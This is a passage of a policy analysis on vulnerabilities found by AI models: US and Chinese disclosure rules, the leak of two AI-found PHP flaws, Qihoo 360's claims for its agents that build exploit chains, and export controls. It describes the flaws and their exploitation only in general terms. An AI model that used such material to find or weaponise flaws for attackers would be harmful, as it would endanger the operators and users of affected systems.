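The government has confirmed some uses of Mythos. *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in June that testing of the model had uncovered flaws in secret government systems. The NSA also has to know such models well, because the order requires its director to decide which ones are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models".

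Flaws found while defending the government's own systems can also be used for attack. Classified systems often run commercial software, and a flaw in that software may also exist on computers in Beijing. If the NSA found such a flaw with Mythos, the VEP would normally apply. There is no confirmation that the NSA also runs Mythos on foreign products to find ways into them, though its mission suggests it would have good reason to.

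In June the government also forced Anthropic to take Mythos and a related model, Claude Fable 5, offline because of security concerns, The Record reported, and relaxed the order weeks later. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group at Georgia Tech, described the measure as export controls. So when agencies want to use commercial models for security work, another part of the government may cut off access for the defenders they hope to help.

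### The PHP flaws

In October 2026, two AI-found flaws in PHP, a free programming language used by about 70% of the world's websites, became public before a fix was available. The first flaw occurs when a PHP process runs out of memory, abandons its current task and jumps to another part of the program. If it was halfway through building a piece of data, the unfinished data stays in memory, and the code that cleans up afterwards treats it as complete. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) explains that an attacker can use a carefully designed web request to exploit this and take control of the server. The second flaw is similar. After a fatal error, PHP can keep using memory that it has already released.

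The PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, had known about the underlying problem since 2024 but had not found a way to exploit it or a good fix. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026), the foundation asked for an audit, and the Californian security company Calif began one on 30 July 2026 with OpenAI's tools. The audit was part of OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, in which security engineers check findings before maintainers see them. On 11 August a Calif researcher found an exploitable flaw, and OpenAI's researchers found it the same day.

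Wiz, a security company that Google owns, also used AI to search PHP. Tom's Hardware reports that Wiz found a further flaw, whereas MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws* reports that it independently found both. If MeriTalk is right, two teams with AI tools found the same flaws within about two months, after people had overlooked their importance for years. One famous case is not enough to estimate how often flaws are rediscovered, but it should worry an agency holding a secret flaw in public code. But a consultant quoted in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* said that a human had still decided where the model should look, building on a similar bug from 2004.

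#### Who knew before the fix

PHP's maintainers knew from the start, and the researchers also worked with WordPress, whose website software runs on PHP (Richter, 2026, *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites*). Wiz and the internet services company Cloudflare helped prepare protections. Linux distributors and companies that support older versions of PHP received the patches in advance, according to ITPro's *Update issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities*.

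Part of the American government also knew about the flaws. OpenAI said that it and its partners had contacted CISA, the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House's Super Intelligence Force and international partners, MeriTalk reports. MeriTalk does not date these contacts or name the foreign partners. The Super Intelligence Force probably heard late, because President Trump appointed its head only on 4 October. Its head is also the director of national intelligence, according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026), so the director may have known about the flaws before the fix came out.

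The NSA is not on OpenAI's list. On 21 October the agency warned organisations to take their websites offline if they could not fix them immediately, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Saves the Day—and Could Bring Doom Tomorrow*. The warning does not show that the NSA had advance notice, because news of the flaws had leaked the day before.

The agencies that OpenAI did contact were in much the same position as China's MIIT when a Chinese maker reports a flaw to it, except that OpenAI and its partners chose whom to contact and when.

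#### How the secret got out

The PHP Foundation planned to release the fix on 22 October. On 17 October, 67 days after Calif's discovery, someone tried to exploit PHP on one of the decoy servers that Amazon runs to observe attackers. The attempt came through an anonymising network, and Amazon could not tell how the attacker had learned about the flaws (TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026)). One of the many people who knew may have leaked the details, or the attacker may have found a flaw independently, as Wiz did.

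On 20 October, a self-employed consultant publicly leaked news of the coming fixes on Hacker News, a technology forum. He later apologised, saying a contact had told him there was no embargo and that someone had told her the same. Other leaks were already circulating, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*. The foundation brought the release forward to 14:00 UTC on 21 October, but the software company Chainguard published its fix more than six hours early. Its chief executive said he had consulted several researchers first.

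Richter reports that Amazon traced the earliest public exploit code to about 02:00 UTC that day, 12 hours before the official patch. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* reports that Cloudflare had protections running about nine hours before the announcement, including for non-paying customers. Cloudflare saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement and millions by the end of the day.

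Few of these attempts seem to have succeeded. The flaws are hard to exploit because the attacker has to adapt the exploit to each version of PHP and to how each server uses it. The main confirmed break-ins were against firewalls made by the American company Palo Alto Networks, whose management pages run on PHP. The security company Dream found that attackers had selected 240 vulnerable firewalls in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea and taken control of 24, including some belonging to an organisation affiliated with the American government.

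Dream suspects a link to China because of the language of the attackers' prompts, their working hours and their choice of targets. It has not attributed the campaign to a particular group (Cybernews' *China-linked hackers exploit PHP2Shell to breach US government network*). The attacks began on 23 October, according to TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* (2026). By then the patch and several exploits had been public for two days, so the attackers did not need advance notice.

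#### What Chinese bodies knew

The first official Chinese warning in the available accounts came on 22 October, a day after the fix. The MIIT said that its reporting platform had detected the two flaws through monitoring, according to 洪's *PHP爆嚴重安全漏洞 中國發防範PHP遠程代碼執行超危漏洞風險提示*. The notice also said that PHP's developers had already released fixes, although its mention of detection might suggest that the ministry discovered the flaws itself. The Chinese technology site ITHome had reported the leak the day before, while the patch was still pending (*9.2 评分：PHP 拉响安全警报，今天将修复 2 个高危漏洞*).

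These accounts neither show nor rule out that a Chinese body had advance notice. OpenAI's international partners and the Linux distributors that received the patches early are unnamed. If one of those distributors was Chinese, the 2021 rules may have required it to tell the MIIT about the flaws within two days of learning of them. The rules are as unclear on this point as they were for Alibaba and Log4j.

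Operators in China were also slower to install the patch. A week after the release, they had patched only 4% of the affected services, compared with more than a quarter in the United States, according to figures from the internet-scanning company Censys cited in Che's *Why the Cyberpocalypse Might Hit China Harder*. Old software is a likelier cause of the gap than a lack of advance notice, which probably explains little of it because most operators in both countries had to wait for the public release. About 75% of the PHP installations that outsiders can identify in China use outdated versions (The Tribune, *What the PHP flaws tell us about China's cyber defence environment*, 2026), and the PHP project did not release fixes for versions 8.1 and older.

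### Proposals and objections

In September 2026, Healey and Daniel argued that the government needed to change how it decides which flaws to keep for offensive operations, because AI would soon find many more of them. The number of flaws alone would strain the VEP. If an agency ran a search as large as Anthropic's scan of open-source projects was by May 2026, and submitted only one candidate in ten, the other agencies would have about 2,300 cases to examine, with five business days to respond to each.

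Agencies could decide faster by ruling on whole classes of flaws at once. For example, they could agree to disclose every flaw in widely used open-source software unless an agency asked for an exception within a few days. The same method could increase secrecy if agencies agreed to keep every flaw in certain foreign products secret. Reformers would therefore have to settle whether disclosure remains the default, as well as how to speed up decisions. Because the yearly review is so slow, an automatic expiry date on each decision to withhold a flaw would be a useful safeguard.

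Daniel expects the surge in AI-found flaws to pass. In an AFP interview published by Khaleej Times as *'Tech debt coming due'* (2026), he predicted a "pretty chaotic period" followed by software with fewer flaws, as developers use AI to check their code before releasing it. If he is right, the worst of the strain on the VEP may be temporary.

The Internet Governance Project objects to the clearinghouse itself. It argues that AI companies should give their tools directly to the people who make and run software, as Anthropic did with Glasswing, because those people know their systems best and have the strongest incentive to protect them. It says that sending findings through the government would slow repairs and give officials more control over AI.

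Its main evidence is an earlier government programme, Automated Indicator Sharing, which lets organisations exchange signs of cyber attacks. Participation fell by 65% from its peak in 2020, to 18 federal and 87 other participants in 2024. That year, one private platform supplied 89% of the public collection. This is a good reason to doubt that companies will use Gold Eagle just because it exists. But the older programme mostly deals with traces of attacks, such as suspicious internet addresses, which quickly go out of date. A report of a flaw remains useful until the maker fixes the flaw, and someone still has to prevent the maker from receiving duplicate reports.

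The argument from incentives is also weaker for open-source software. A bank has a strong interest in fixing its own systems, but it may not pay for repairs to PHP. Tom's Hardware reports that the PHP Foundation had one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors to maintain software that most of the web depends on. *Policy Pulse* notes that maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. Giving more people a tool for finding flaws would not help these projects unless someone helped with the repairs. Gold Eagle's engineers could do some of that work, as OpenAI's partners did for PHP.

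After the PHP leak, OpenAI proposed a broader framework in which maintainers, AI developers, security companies and government agencies would check flaws and prepare fixes together (MeriTalk). Such a group could have protections ready when a patch comes out, as Cloudflare did. It would also routinely give agencies details of unfixed flaws, so foreign makers and governments would want to know whether the NSA could use the flaws. The government could partly address that concern by publishing a rule barring any agency from using a flaw for intelligence or attack if it learned of the flaw only through Gold Eagle or a similar group.

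## Who learns of AI-found flaws in China

Chinese companies also use AI to look for flaws. The most publicised systems belong to 360, also known as Qihoo 360, the security company whose head said in 2017 that flaws should stay in China. Some of the flaws it has announced are in American products, so these cases can be used to check whether a Chinese finder still tells the foreign maker and whether the Chinese state also learns of the flaw. Nearly all the information comes from 360 itself, which wants customers and officials to see it as China's counterpart to Anthropic.

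### 360's claims

360's claims to have found nearly 1,000 previously unknown flaws with AI drew attention abroad in April 2026, around the time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The company rated more than 50 of them high-severity, in products that included Windows, Microsoft Office, Android and OpenClaw, an open-source framework for building AI agents. According to SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm’s AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos*, 360 also said its AI system had contributed to about half of the flaws it found at the Tianfu Cup, which it won this year. The Chinese hacking contest began in 2018, after Beijing stopped Chinese researchers from competing abroad.

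The system divides the work among specialised AI agents that look for possible flaws, check whether they are real and build exploit chains, which combine several steps to break into a computer. Eugenio Benincasa, who studies Chinese hacking at ETH Zurich, examined the company's announcements for the research group Natto Thoughts. He thought the system resembled Google's Big Sleep more than Mythos Preview, because it seemed to speed up separate stages of the work rather than reason through the whole process on its own.

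Zhou Hongyi, the founder of 360, presented a tool called Tulongfeng at a Beijing conference on 24 June and called it China's version of Mythos. The company said that the tool had found 3,432 flaws and that the Chinese authorities had confirmed 105 of them. It is unclear whether the total includes the nearly 1,000 flaws from April. Tulongfeng searches open-source code, operating systems and platforms for AI agents, according to ABC Color's *Una empresa china afirma haber desarrollado una herramienta similar al Mythos* (2026), but Zhou gave no details of the 105 confirmed flaws.

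Zhou argued for building such a tool mainly on defensive grounds. He said China would face "one-way transparency" if American organisations could scan Chinese systems with Mythos while Chinese companies had nothing comparable. But The Straits Times' *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he also described AI that finds flaws as a national strategic asset that could give its owner an advantage in attack. Zhou sits on China's top political advisory body (Quartz, 2026). His speech doesn't show that 360 gives its findings to state hackers, but he evidently saw no need to present the tool as purely defensive.

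### What outsiders have checked

Reuters could not verify the June totals, and 360 did not immediately respond to questions about the April ones, according to Insurance Journal. The 105 confirmed flaws are about 3% of Tulongfeng's total. The other 97% were not necessarily false alarms, because 360 may have sent the authorities only a few of its findings, or the authorities may have checked only a few. Anthropic and its partners checked 1,752 serious candidate flaws found by Anthropic's model and confirmed more than 90%, but nobody has published a similar check of 360's findings.

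Outsiders can check more about two flaws in Microsoft products, which the Chinese state-run news site Huanqiu described in *360发现全球高危漏洞 漏洞挖掘智能体首次披露*. One was in Office, where it had gone unnoticed for eight years, and could let an attacker take control of a computer when its user opened a document. The other had been in the Windows kernel for nearly five years and could let an attacker who already had limited access to a computer gain full control.

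stack.watch's *Microsoft Office Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) confirms that the Office flaw exists, listing it as CVE-2026-32190, published on 14 April 2026. It describes the flaw as a use-after-free error, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. Huanqiu reports that Microsoft's security team thanked 360 for finding it. Such a credit is good evidence that 360 reported the flaw, but it doesn't show that an AI agent found it or did so in only minutes, as 360 claims.

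360's claim to have found the Windows kernel flaw is more doubtful. SecurityWeek identifies the flaw as CVE-2026-24293 and reports that Microsoft credits researchers from Taiwan and South Korea with the discovery. 360 may have exaggerated, or it may have found the flaw independently and either reported it to Microsoft too late for credit or told only a Chinese database. Huanqiu mentions Microsoft's thanks only for the Office flaw, which fits any of these explanations. If 360 did find the kernel flaw, this would be another case of rediscovery, like the PHP flaws.

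### Where the flaws went

Huanqiu reports that 360 sent both Microsoft flaws to the "national vulnerability database" and that both now have fixes. The phrase could refer to the MIIT's platform, the CNVD or the CNNVD (run by the Ministry of State Security, or MSS), since all three have similar names. The CNNVD is a plausible candidate because Benincasa's *From World Champions to State Assets*, in War on the Rocks, lists 360 among the 29 companies in the CNNVD's top tier of suppliers, which have to submit at least 35 flaws a year.

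| Finding | Did the Chinese state learn of it? | Did the maker learn of it from 360? |
|---|---|---|
| Office flaw, CVE-2026-32190 | Yes, according to 360, through an unnamed national database | Yes, judging by Microsoft's reported credit |
| Windows kernel flaw, CVE-2026-24293 | Yes, according to 360, through the same unnamed database | Unclear; Microsoft credits other researchers |
| The rest of the nearly 1,000 flaws claimed in April | Unknown | Unknown |
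| 105 of Tulongfeng's flaws | Yes, if the authorities confirmed them as 360 says | Unknown |
| Tulongfeng's other 3,327 flaws | Unknown | Unknown |

If 360's account is accurate, at least 105 of its AI-found flaws reached a Chinese authority, while only one is reported to have been credited by a foreign maker. This comparison may exaggerate the difference. Some of the 105 could be in Chinese products, whose makers would be the right people to tell, and others may still be awaiting a patch. Open-source projects also do not always name who reported a flaw.

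Some Chinese companies may also learn of 360's findings before others. Chen, Zhao and Yu (2026) write in *360公司推出针对Claude Mythos的回应性产品,引发在华企业非对称AI风险*, a note from the consultancy Gartner, that 360 offers its tool only to select domestic partners. They warn that other companies in China face a "double exclusion", presumably because they cannot use Mythos either. A Chinese hospital that is not a partner might have to wait for a public patch, while a partner could search for the same flaw and protect itself earlier. There is reason for some caution about the warning, though not about the reported restriction, because Gartner sells advice to technology managers who worry about such risks.

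#### Who heard first about the Office flaw

Microsoft's credit suggests that the 2021 rules did not stop 360 from reporting abroad. US trade restrictions did not stop it either, although Microsoft had credited 360 with few flaws after the company was added to the Entity List in 2020. Other Chinese researchers had also continued to report to Microsoft after the 2021 rules took effect. Yuki Chen, a former member of a 360 team, topped Microsoft's global researcher ranking for three years in a row, according to Benincasa's article, which uses data up to the end of 2023.

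The credit does not show whom 360 told first. 360 could have told Microsoft and the Chinese database on the same day, or told either one weeks before the other. Any of these would be lawful, because the rules allow finders to report a flaw to a foreign maker and encourage them to report it to the state. If 360 told the state first, Chinese services had extra time to study the flaw before Microsoft could start on a fix. Even if 360 told Microsoft first, the services could have learned of the flaw well before the patch came out on 14 April.

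Two dates would show whether the flaw reached Microsoft or the Chinese database first. The CVE record would give an approximate date for Microsoft, because it includes the date when someone reserved the CVE number, which Mosk notes is typically when the maker accepts a report or confirms a flaw. The date when 360 submitted the flaw to the Chinese database would have to come from 360 or the authorities.

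### The reporting duty and AI

China had not amended the 2021 rules by the time Mosk wrote in November 2026. Their reporting duty applies whether a person or a machine finds the flaw. If Huawei used an AI system to find a flaw in its own router, it would have two days to tell the MIIT.

The rules are harder to apply when AI produces a long list of suspected flaws. It is unclear whether the two-day reporting period would start when the AI flags suspicious code or when an engineer confirms the flaw. A Chinese maker with a list as long as Anthropic's would overwhelm the MIIT if it reported every candidate within two days. But if the period starts only at confirmation, the maker could delay its reports by checking the candidates slowly.

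The two-day reporting duty did not apply to 360 for the Office flaw, because 360 does not make Office. The company either reported the flaw voluntarily or did so under another obligation, such as its commitments to the CNNVD.

### Benincasa's argument

Benincasa told Insurance Journal that improvements in AI tools for finding flaws can "translate more directly into offensive use" by the state in China than in the United States. He argues that this is because Chinese law forces researchers to give their findings to the authorities and private companies work closely with the state.

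In War on the Rocks, Benincasa describes a division of labour in which a few elite researchers find flaws in foreign products, government agencies collect the flaws, and hackers under government contract use them. The researchers can keep winning prizes and helping Microsoft without taking part in any attack. The state gets free access to flaws it would otherwise have to find itself or buy.

He overstates the legal duty when he writes that the rules require Chinese researchers to hand over any zero-day within 48 hours. That limit applies only to makers reporting flaws in their own products. Compulsory reporting therefore mostly covers flaws in products made in China. Some of these would be useful for spying abroad, since TP-Link's routers are common in other countries. Foreign companies that do business in China may have to report too. But flaws in Windows or Office, which a Chinese intelligence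 service would presumably want most against American targets, reach the state mainly when finders choose to report them or have agreed to.

That choice may not be very free. Benincasa contrasts Alibaba, which lost its partnership with the MIIT after telling Apache about the Log4j flaw, with the online retailer Pinduoduo. Reports in 2023 said that Pinduoduo had formed a team of about 100 people to find flaws in Android phones and exploit them to spy on customers and competitors. It disbanded the team but faced no penalty under the 2021 rules, although Article 4 forbids exploiting flaws this way. Benincasa concludes that the government punishes companies for keeping flaws from it and tolerates misuse that may serve its interests. Two cases are too few to show that this is a policy, and the MIIT may have acted against Alibaba under a contract. Even so, a researcher who has found a serious flaw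 with AI would have reason to tell the authorities.

The CNNVD supports Benincasa's argument better than the 2021 rules do. The MSS runs it, and although membership is voluntary, members agree to supply flaws. AI also makes its quotas much easier to meet. If 360 really found nearly 1,000 flaws, fewer than 4% of them would meet its yearly minimum of 35. It could submit only that minimum or all of them, so outsiders can't use the quota to estimate how many AI-found flaws the MSS receives.

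360 also leads a national centre for cybersecurity cooperation between civilian companies and the military, and Benincasa cites reports that 360 sold data about its antivirus customers to i-SOON, a government contractor. These ties make it more plausible that 360 would pass on a useful flaw, but they don't establish that any particular flaw found by its AI agents was used in an attack.

#### What AI would change

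AI could make the state less dependent on a few researchers. Between 2017 and 2020, 360's teams accounted for about 60% of the flaws that Chinese researchers reported to Microsoft. Chen alone made nearly 70% of his team's submissions. When he and several colleagues left in 2020 to found Cyber Kunlun, 360's reports to Microsoft dropped sharply. Their departure may also explain part of the fall in Chinese credits that Scott and colleagues attributed to the Entity List. If an AI system can do much of what Chen did, 360 can keep finding flaws after its best people leave, and other companies can find them without hiring someone like him.

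More discoveries would help state hackers only if they could use them. Someone has to choose flaws in products that the targets run, turn them into reliable exploits and attack without being noticed. 360 says that its agents already automate part of this work by building exploit chains. If they work as claimed, hackers would save more time if the database received the finished chain as well as the flaw. The rules do not require finders to supply exploits, and it isn't known whether 360 supplies them.

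Chinese researchers supplied 27% of all the flaws reported to Microsoft, Apple and Google's Android programme between 2017 and 2023. Benincasa acknowledges that this should have helped those companies protect their products, yet Chinese state groups kept breaking into them. He suggests that the hackers may combine several flaws, or that their targets may be slow to install patches or have poor security in general. Chinese companies may also report some flaws to makers and give others only to the state. AI would make this easier, because a company that had found hundreds of flaws could earn credit abroad by reporting a few and still have plenty left for the state.

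#### The comparison with the United States

An American company that finds a flaw with AI may choose to tell only the maker, and the government sets no quota of flaws it must report. If the company tells an agency, the VEP charter at least arguably requires a review, with a preference for disclosure. China has published no process for judging whether it would be better to have Microsoft fix a flaw that 360 submits. On both points, Benincasa is right that the Chinese state has easier access to what private companies find.

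The American government has other ways to turn AI into hacking capability, such as buying flaws from companies or using a company's model to search for flaws itself. Because the strongest models are American, a US agency with early access to one may gain more from its own searches than the MSS gains from companies' reports. Benincasa therefore makes a stronger case about how flaws move from private companies to the state than about whether China will gain more from AI overall.

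### Signs of tighter secrecy after Mythos

If Beijing had decided that AI made flaws more valuable as secrets, it might have told Chinese makers to publish fewer of them. Mosk looked for signs of this because the main part of his study uses Chinese companies as a comparison group. A flaw in a Chinese product can become public in three ways: the maker can publish it with a CVE number, an independent organisation outside China can do so at a researcher's request, or it can appear only in the CNVD. A stricter policy would mainly affect the makers and the CNVD, so independent organisations would publish a larger share of the flaws that became public.

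Mosk compared the six months before April 2026 with the six months that followed:

| Indicator | Expected change under a stricter policy | October 2025 to March 2026 | April to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws published each month by Chinese makers | Fall | 46 | 62 |
| Share published through independent organisations | Rise | 63% | 61% |
| Share with a CVE number | Fall | 94% | 95% |
| Independent researchers credited each month | Fall | 50 | 57 |
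| Median days from reserving a CVE number to publication | Rise | 1.6 | 8.1 |

The number of researchers credited for the first time on a Chinese product rose from 35 a month to 44, and researchers' credits on flaws that Chinese makers published themselves rose from 19 a month to 32. Researchers earn credit and bounties only if someone publishes what they find, so some would probably have moved to other products if they had expected more secrecy.

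Only the delay before publication changed in the direction expected under a stricter policy. This is weak evidence of such a policy, because the median delay was already 7.9 days in 2024 and Chinese makers sometimes publish old flaws in large batches. The number of flaws that appear only in the CNVD had fallen almost to zero by September 2025, so it could not show a further restriction after April. Together, the figures are fairly good evidence against a sudden order to publish fewer flaws in Chinese products.

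They are much weaker evidence about Benincasa's argument. Chinese makers already had to report flaws in their products to the MIIT before April, so the state could have passed more of those reports to its hackers without changing when or where the flaws became public. Mosk also acknowledges that public data cannot show flaws that never reach a public database. If AI helped Chinese makers find twice as many flaws and the state kept half of the additional ones secret, the number published would still rise.

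The figures also leave out flaws in foreign products. Mosk's data lists the Office flaw under Microsoft, even though a Chinese company reported it. If 360 found 50 more flaws in Windows and told only the MSS, none of these indicators would change.

Counting the credits that Microsoft, Apple and Google have given Chinese researchers since April 2026 would better test whether those researchers still report flaws abroad. If AI had greatly increased the number of flaws Chinese companies find but their credits had stayed the same, outsiders would have reason to ask where the additional flaws had gone. The credits would not show which flaws the companies had also given to the state, or when.

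## Laws and company rules that stop findings at the border

If the Chinese security company 360 finds a flaw in Windows, Chinese law allows it to tell Microsoft, but not an American security company that could protect Windows users while Microsoft prepares a patch. American law limits what people can send to China, and some American companies have stricter rules of their own. Most of these barriers concern unpublished flaws.

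### China's foreign-transfer clause

Article 9(7) of the 2021 rules forbids finders from giving unpublished information about a flaw to any overseas organisation or individual except the product's maker. The Chinese term for "overseas" normally includes Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan.

The clause has an exception for makers, but it stops a finder from warning CISA, CERT/CC or a foreign hospital that uses the product. Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* leaves out the exception and describes a ban on disclosure to foreign entities, which would have made 360's report of the Office flaw illegal. Schneier (2021), in *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits*, mentions the exception but concludes that the rules just block the trade in cyber weapons, when they also block those warnings.

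A Chinese researcher who had found the PHP flaws, for example, could have told PHP's maintainers but not Cloudflare, which needed the details to prepare its protections. Maintainers outside China could still have passed the report to Cloudflare. The clause makes a Chinese finder depend on the maker to warn anyone else abroad.

It is unclear whether the clause treats a foreign bug-bounty platform, which collects reports and pays rewards on behalf of makers, as the maker's agent or as a separate overseas organisation. Katie Moussouris, who pioneered bug-bounty programmes, told The Record she worried that Western platforms would have to give the MIIT their Chinese researchers' reports within two days, even when the flaw was in a foreign product. The text gives this limited support, since the two-day duty falls on product makers.

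Duan and Xie list the foreign-transfer ban among the duties of people who discover, collect or publish flaws, but not among the duties of product makers. This makes sense, because makers have to warn their suppliers and customers, some of whom are abroad. But a company such as Huawei also searches for flaws in other companies' products, and the ban probably covers the flaws it finds there.

### Secrecy and data laws

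China's State Secrets Law could add another barrier. The 2024 revision defines a state secret as a matter of national security or national interest that officials have designated through a legal procedure and that only a limited group may know for a set time, according to a Japanese translation by JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency. Even a serious flaw is therefore a state secret only if officials designate it. They could do so after it reaches a government database, but it is unclear whether the company that found it could then still tell Microsoft.

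Recorded Future also names the National Intelligence Law and the Data Security Law. The National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work, so it may help flaws reach the state, but it does not stop them from leaving the country. The Data Security Law requires companies to get a government security assessment before they send "important data" abroad, and approval before they give foreign courts or police any data stored in China. Since 2024, companies have been able to treat data as ordinary unless officials have told them or publicly announced that it is important. A report on one flaw in an office program would probably not count as important data, but a list of weak points in the power grid might.

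In the United States, Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify information that the government owns, produces or controls if its release could damage national security, so the NSA can classify a flaw it finds. A flaw Anthropic finds on its own is not government information, so Anthropic can report it to a Chinese maker without breaching the order. That might change if Anthropic found the flaw under a contract with a government agency.

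Secrecy laws restrict individual officials and contractors more than they restrict the state. A government that has classified information about a flaw can decide to release it, so these laws would not prevent a deliberate exchange between the U.S. and Chinese governments.

### American export controls

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of hacking tools. *Applying Commerce Dept.'s New Cybersecurity Export Rule* (Soliman, De and Nadadur, 2022) traces the controls to years of negotiation under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among exporting countries. BIS issued the controls in October 2021 and revised them in May 2022.

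The controls centre on "intrusion software", which evades a computer's defences to take or change data or to run an outsider's instructions. Many exploits fit this definition, but BIS controls the tools that generate, deliver or command intrusion software and the technical knowledge needed to develop it, not the software itself. BIS's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) explain that these controls do not cover exploits or information about the discovery of a flaw. Nor do they cover published material. Exploits built for military use may come under separate arms-export rules.

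In the FreeBSD case, the controls would not have covered the exploit that Mythos Preview wrote or the description of the flaw. They might have covered unpublished instructions for building similar exploits, and a product designed to generate and deliver them. The controls fit the model itself less well because they apply to software "specially designed or modified" for such purposes, and Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model.

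#### The ACE exception

Licence exception ACE, short for Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, lets exporters send controlled items to most countries without applying for a licence. For China, the answer depends on who receives the item and why, according to the current text in eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*:

| Recipient in China | Can an American use ACE? |
|---|---|
| Subsidiary of an American company, bank, insurer or hospital | Yes, for hacking-related tools and knowledge |
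| Other private company or person | Only for vulnerability disclosure or incident response |
| Government body | No, even for vulnerability disclosure or incident response |

Vulnerability disclosure here means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, or analysing it with them, so that they can resolve it. Government bodies include anyone acting on their behalf, as well as utilities and transport companies in which a government holds at least 25% of the votes or can appoint most of the board. China's large state-owned telephone companies would therefore count as government bodies. The definition excludes banks, including state-owned ones.

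ACE makes an exception for the national incident response teams of a few countries in the same restricted group as China. Soliman and colleagues list Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan. Taiwan's team can therefore receive a controlled tool to help it fix a flaw, but China's team, CNCERT/CC, cannot.

The US export control on technical knowledge excludes vulnerability disclosure and incident response, whoever the recipient is. An American engineer could therefore tell a Chinese government coordinator how a flaw works so that the coordinator can get it fixed, but would need a licence to send a controlled tool for testing it. BIS's broader statement that exports to such officials need a licence even for disclosure applies only to items that remain controlled.

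The law firm Linklaters reads the rules more strictly in *US-China Tech* (2022), saying that an American company needs a licence before it sends any security alert about its products to a business partner that the Chinese government partly owns. This seems too broad, because an alert normally contains no controlled tool and the 25% test covers only utilities, transport companies and certain arms suppliers. BIS also says that companies may freely name products they believe have a flaw, describe attackers' methods and warn network owners that someone may have broken in.

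Even so, the rules could discourage companies from sharing information they are free to share. Microsoft complained that the licensing requirements were "so complex and burdensome" that they would deter cooperation, because companies would have to check each recipient's links to a government. Linklaters reports that BIS refused to remove or change the requirements, citing national security and foreign policy. In one of BIS's own examples, an American security specialist can train the defenders of a private company in a country such as China, but may need a licence if a few government officials, or consultants who work for them, attend the same session.

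Linklaters also describes a conflict for an American company whose Chinese subsidiary makes software. Chinese law gives the subsidiary two days to report a flaw to the MIIT, and a licence is unlikely to arrive that fast. In most cases the company could probably obey both laws by leaving out anything that needed a licence, since the 2021 rules require a description of the flaw but no exploit or testing tool.

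### Four transfers

| Transfer | American rules | Chinese rules |
|---|---|---|
| An American laboratory tells a Chinese maker | Usually allowed; unclear for some companies on the Entity List | Allowed, but the maker must then tell the MIIT |
| A Chinese researcher tells an American maker | Allowed | Allowed |
| Either tells open-source maintainers | Usually allowed | Probably allowed |
| One government tells the other | Export rules allow it; classification may bar it | Secrecy law may bar it; unclear whether the foreign-transfer clause applies |

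#### An American laboratory and a Chinese maker

An American AI laboratory that finds a flaw in a Chinese company's phones can send the company a description and an exploit, because BIS controls neither. License Exception ACE would also let the laboratory send a controlled testing tool if the company is private and needs the tool to fix the flaw.

The answer is less clear if the maker is on the Entity List, because a listing can require a licence even for items that BIS does not otherwise control. In 2020, BIS let Americans continue telling Huawei, a listed company, about flaws in its equipment when this helps keep existing networks secure. A laboratory that wanted to tell 360 about a flaw in 360's antivirus program would need to check whether the company's listing allowed it.

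The laboratory also has to assume that the Chinese state will have the report two days later. ACE does not apply if the exporter has reason to know that someone will use the item to break into computers, and Soliman and colleagues warn that BIS interprets this knowledge broadly. A lawyer might therefore worry about sending a controlled tool to a maker in China. But this would not affect an ordinary report, which the exporter can send without ACE.

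The laboratory could reduce the risk by holding back the exploit, so that the maker's report to the MIIT would contain less that an attacker could use. But the maker might then take longer to understand the flaw, or decide it was harmless, as Carlini and colleagues say they might have done with FreeBSD.

#### A Chinese researcher and an American maker

A report from a Chinese researcher to Microsoft is the simplest of the four transfers because the foreign-transfer clause exempts it and American export controls do not restrict information entering the United States.

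Replying could be harder for Microsoft, because if its engineers sent 360 unpublished technical details, they might be exporting them to a company on the Entity List. Companies that want to avoid this question may prefer not to work with researchers at listed companies at all. This might help explain why Microsoft credited 360 with so few flaws after the listing, though Scott and colleagues did not test that.

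If a product's maker doesn't respond, a Chinese researcher has fewer options than an American one. The American can ask CERT/CC to step in or publish the flaw after 90 days. Article 9's foreign-transfer clause bars the Chinese researcher from going to CERT/CC, and other parts of the article restrict publication, so the main option left is to turn to the Chinese authorities.

#### Open-source maintainers

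The Chinese exception for a "network product provider" probably covers the maintainers of Linux or OpenSSL, since they are the ones who can fix the code. This isn't certain, because they give their code away and many are volunteers. In the Log4j case, the MIIT reportedly complained that Alibaba had failed to tell the ministry promptly, not that it had told Apache.

An American can normally report a flaw to the same maintainers, even if some of them live in China, because the maintainers are responsible for fixing the code and neither the flaw nor the exploit is a controlled item. But if the maintainers share the patch in advance with a Chinese company that sells its own version of Linux, that company may have to inform the MIIT. The maintainers could prevent this by leaving Chinese distributors off the advance list, but those distributors' customers would then get their patches later than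 everyone else.

#### One government and the other

American export controls would not stop the US government from telling Beijing about a flaw, because BIS requires no licence for exports made by a federal agency or on its behalf. The agency would need only to declassify the flaw, if it was secret. A private American company, by contrast, would need a licence to send CNCERT/CC a controlled tool.

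China's foreign-transfer clause would bar a private finder from telling CISA. It is less clear whether the clause binds the ministries that wrote the rules. Cary and Del Rosso found that China's CNCERT/CC has incident-response agreements with at least 31 foreign national response teams. The list of partners and the terms are not public, so it is unknown whether any of the agreements covers unpublished flaws.

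### Company restrictions

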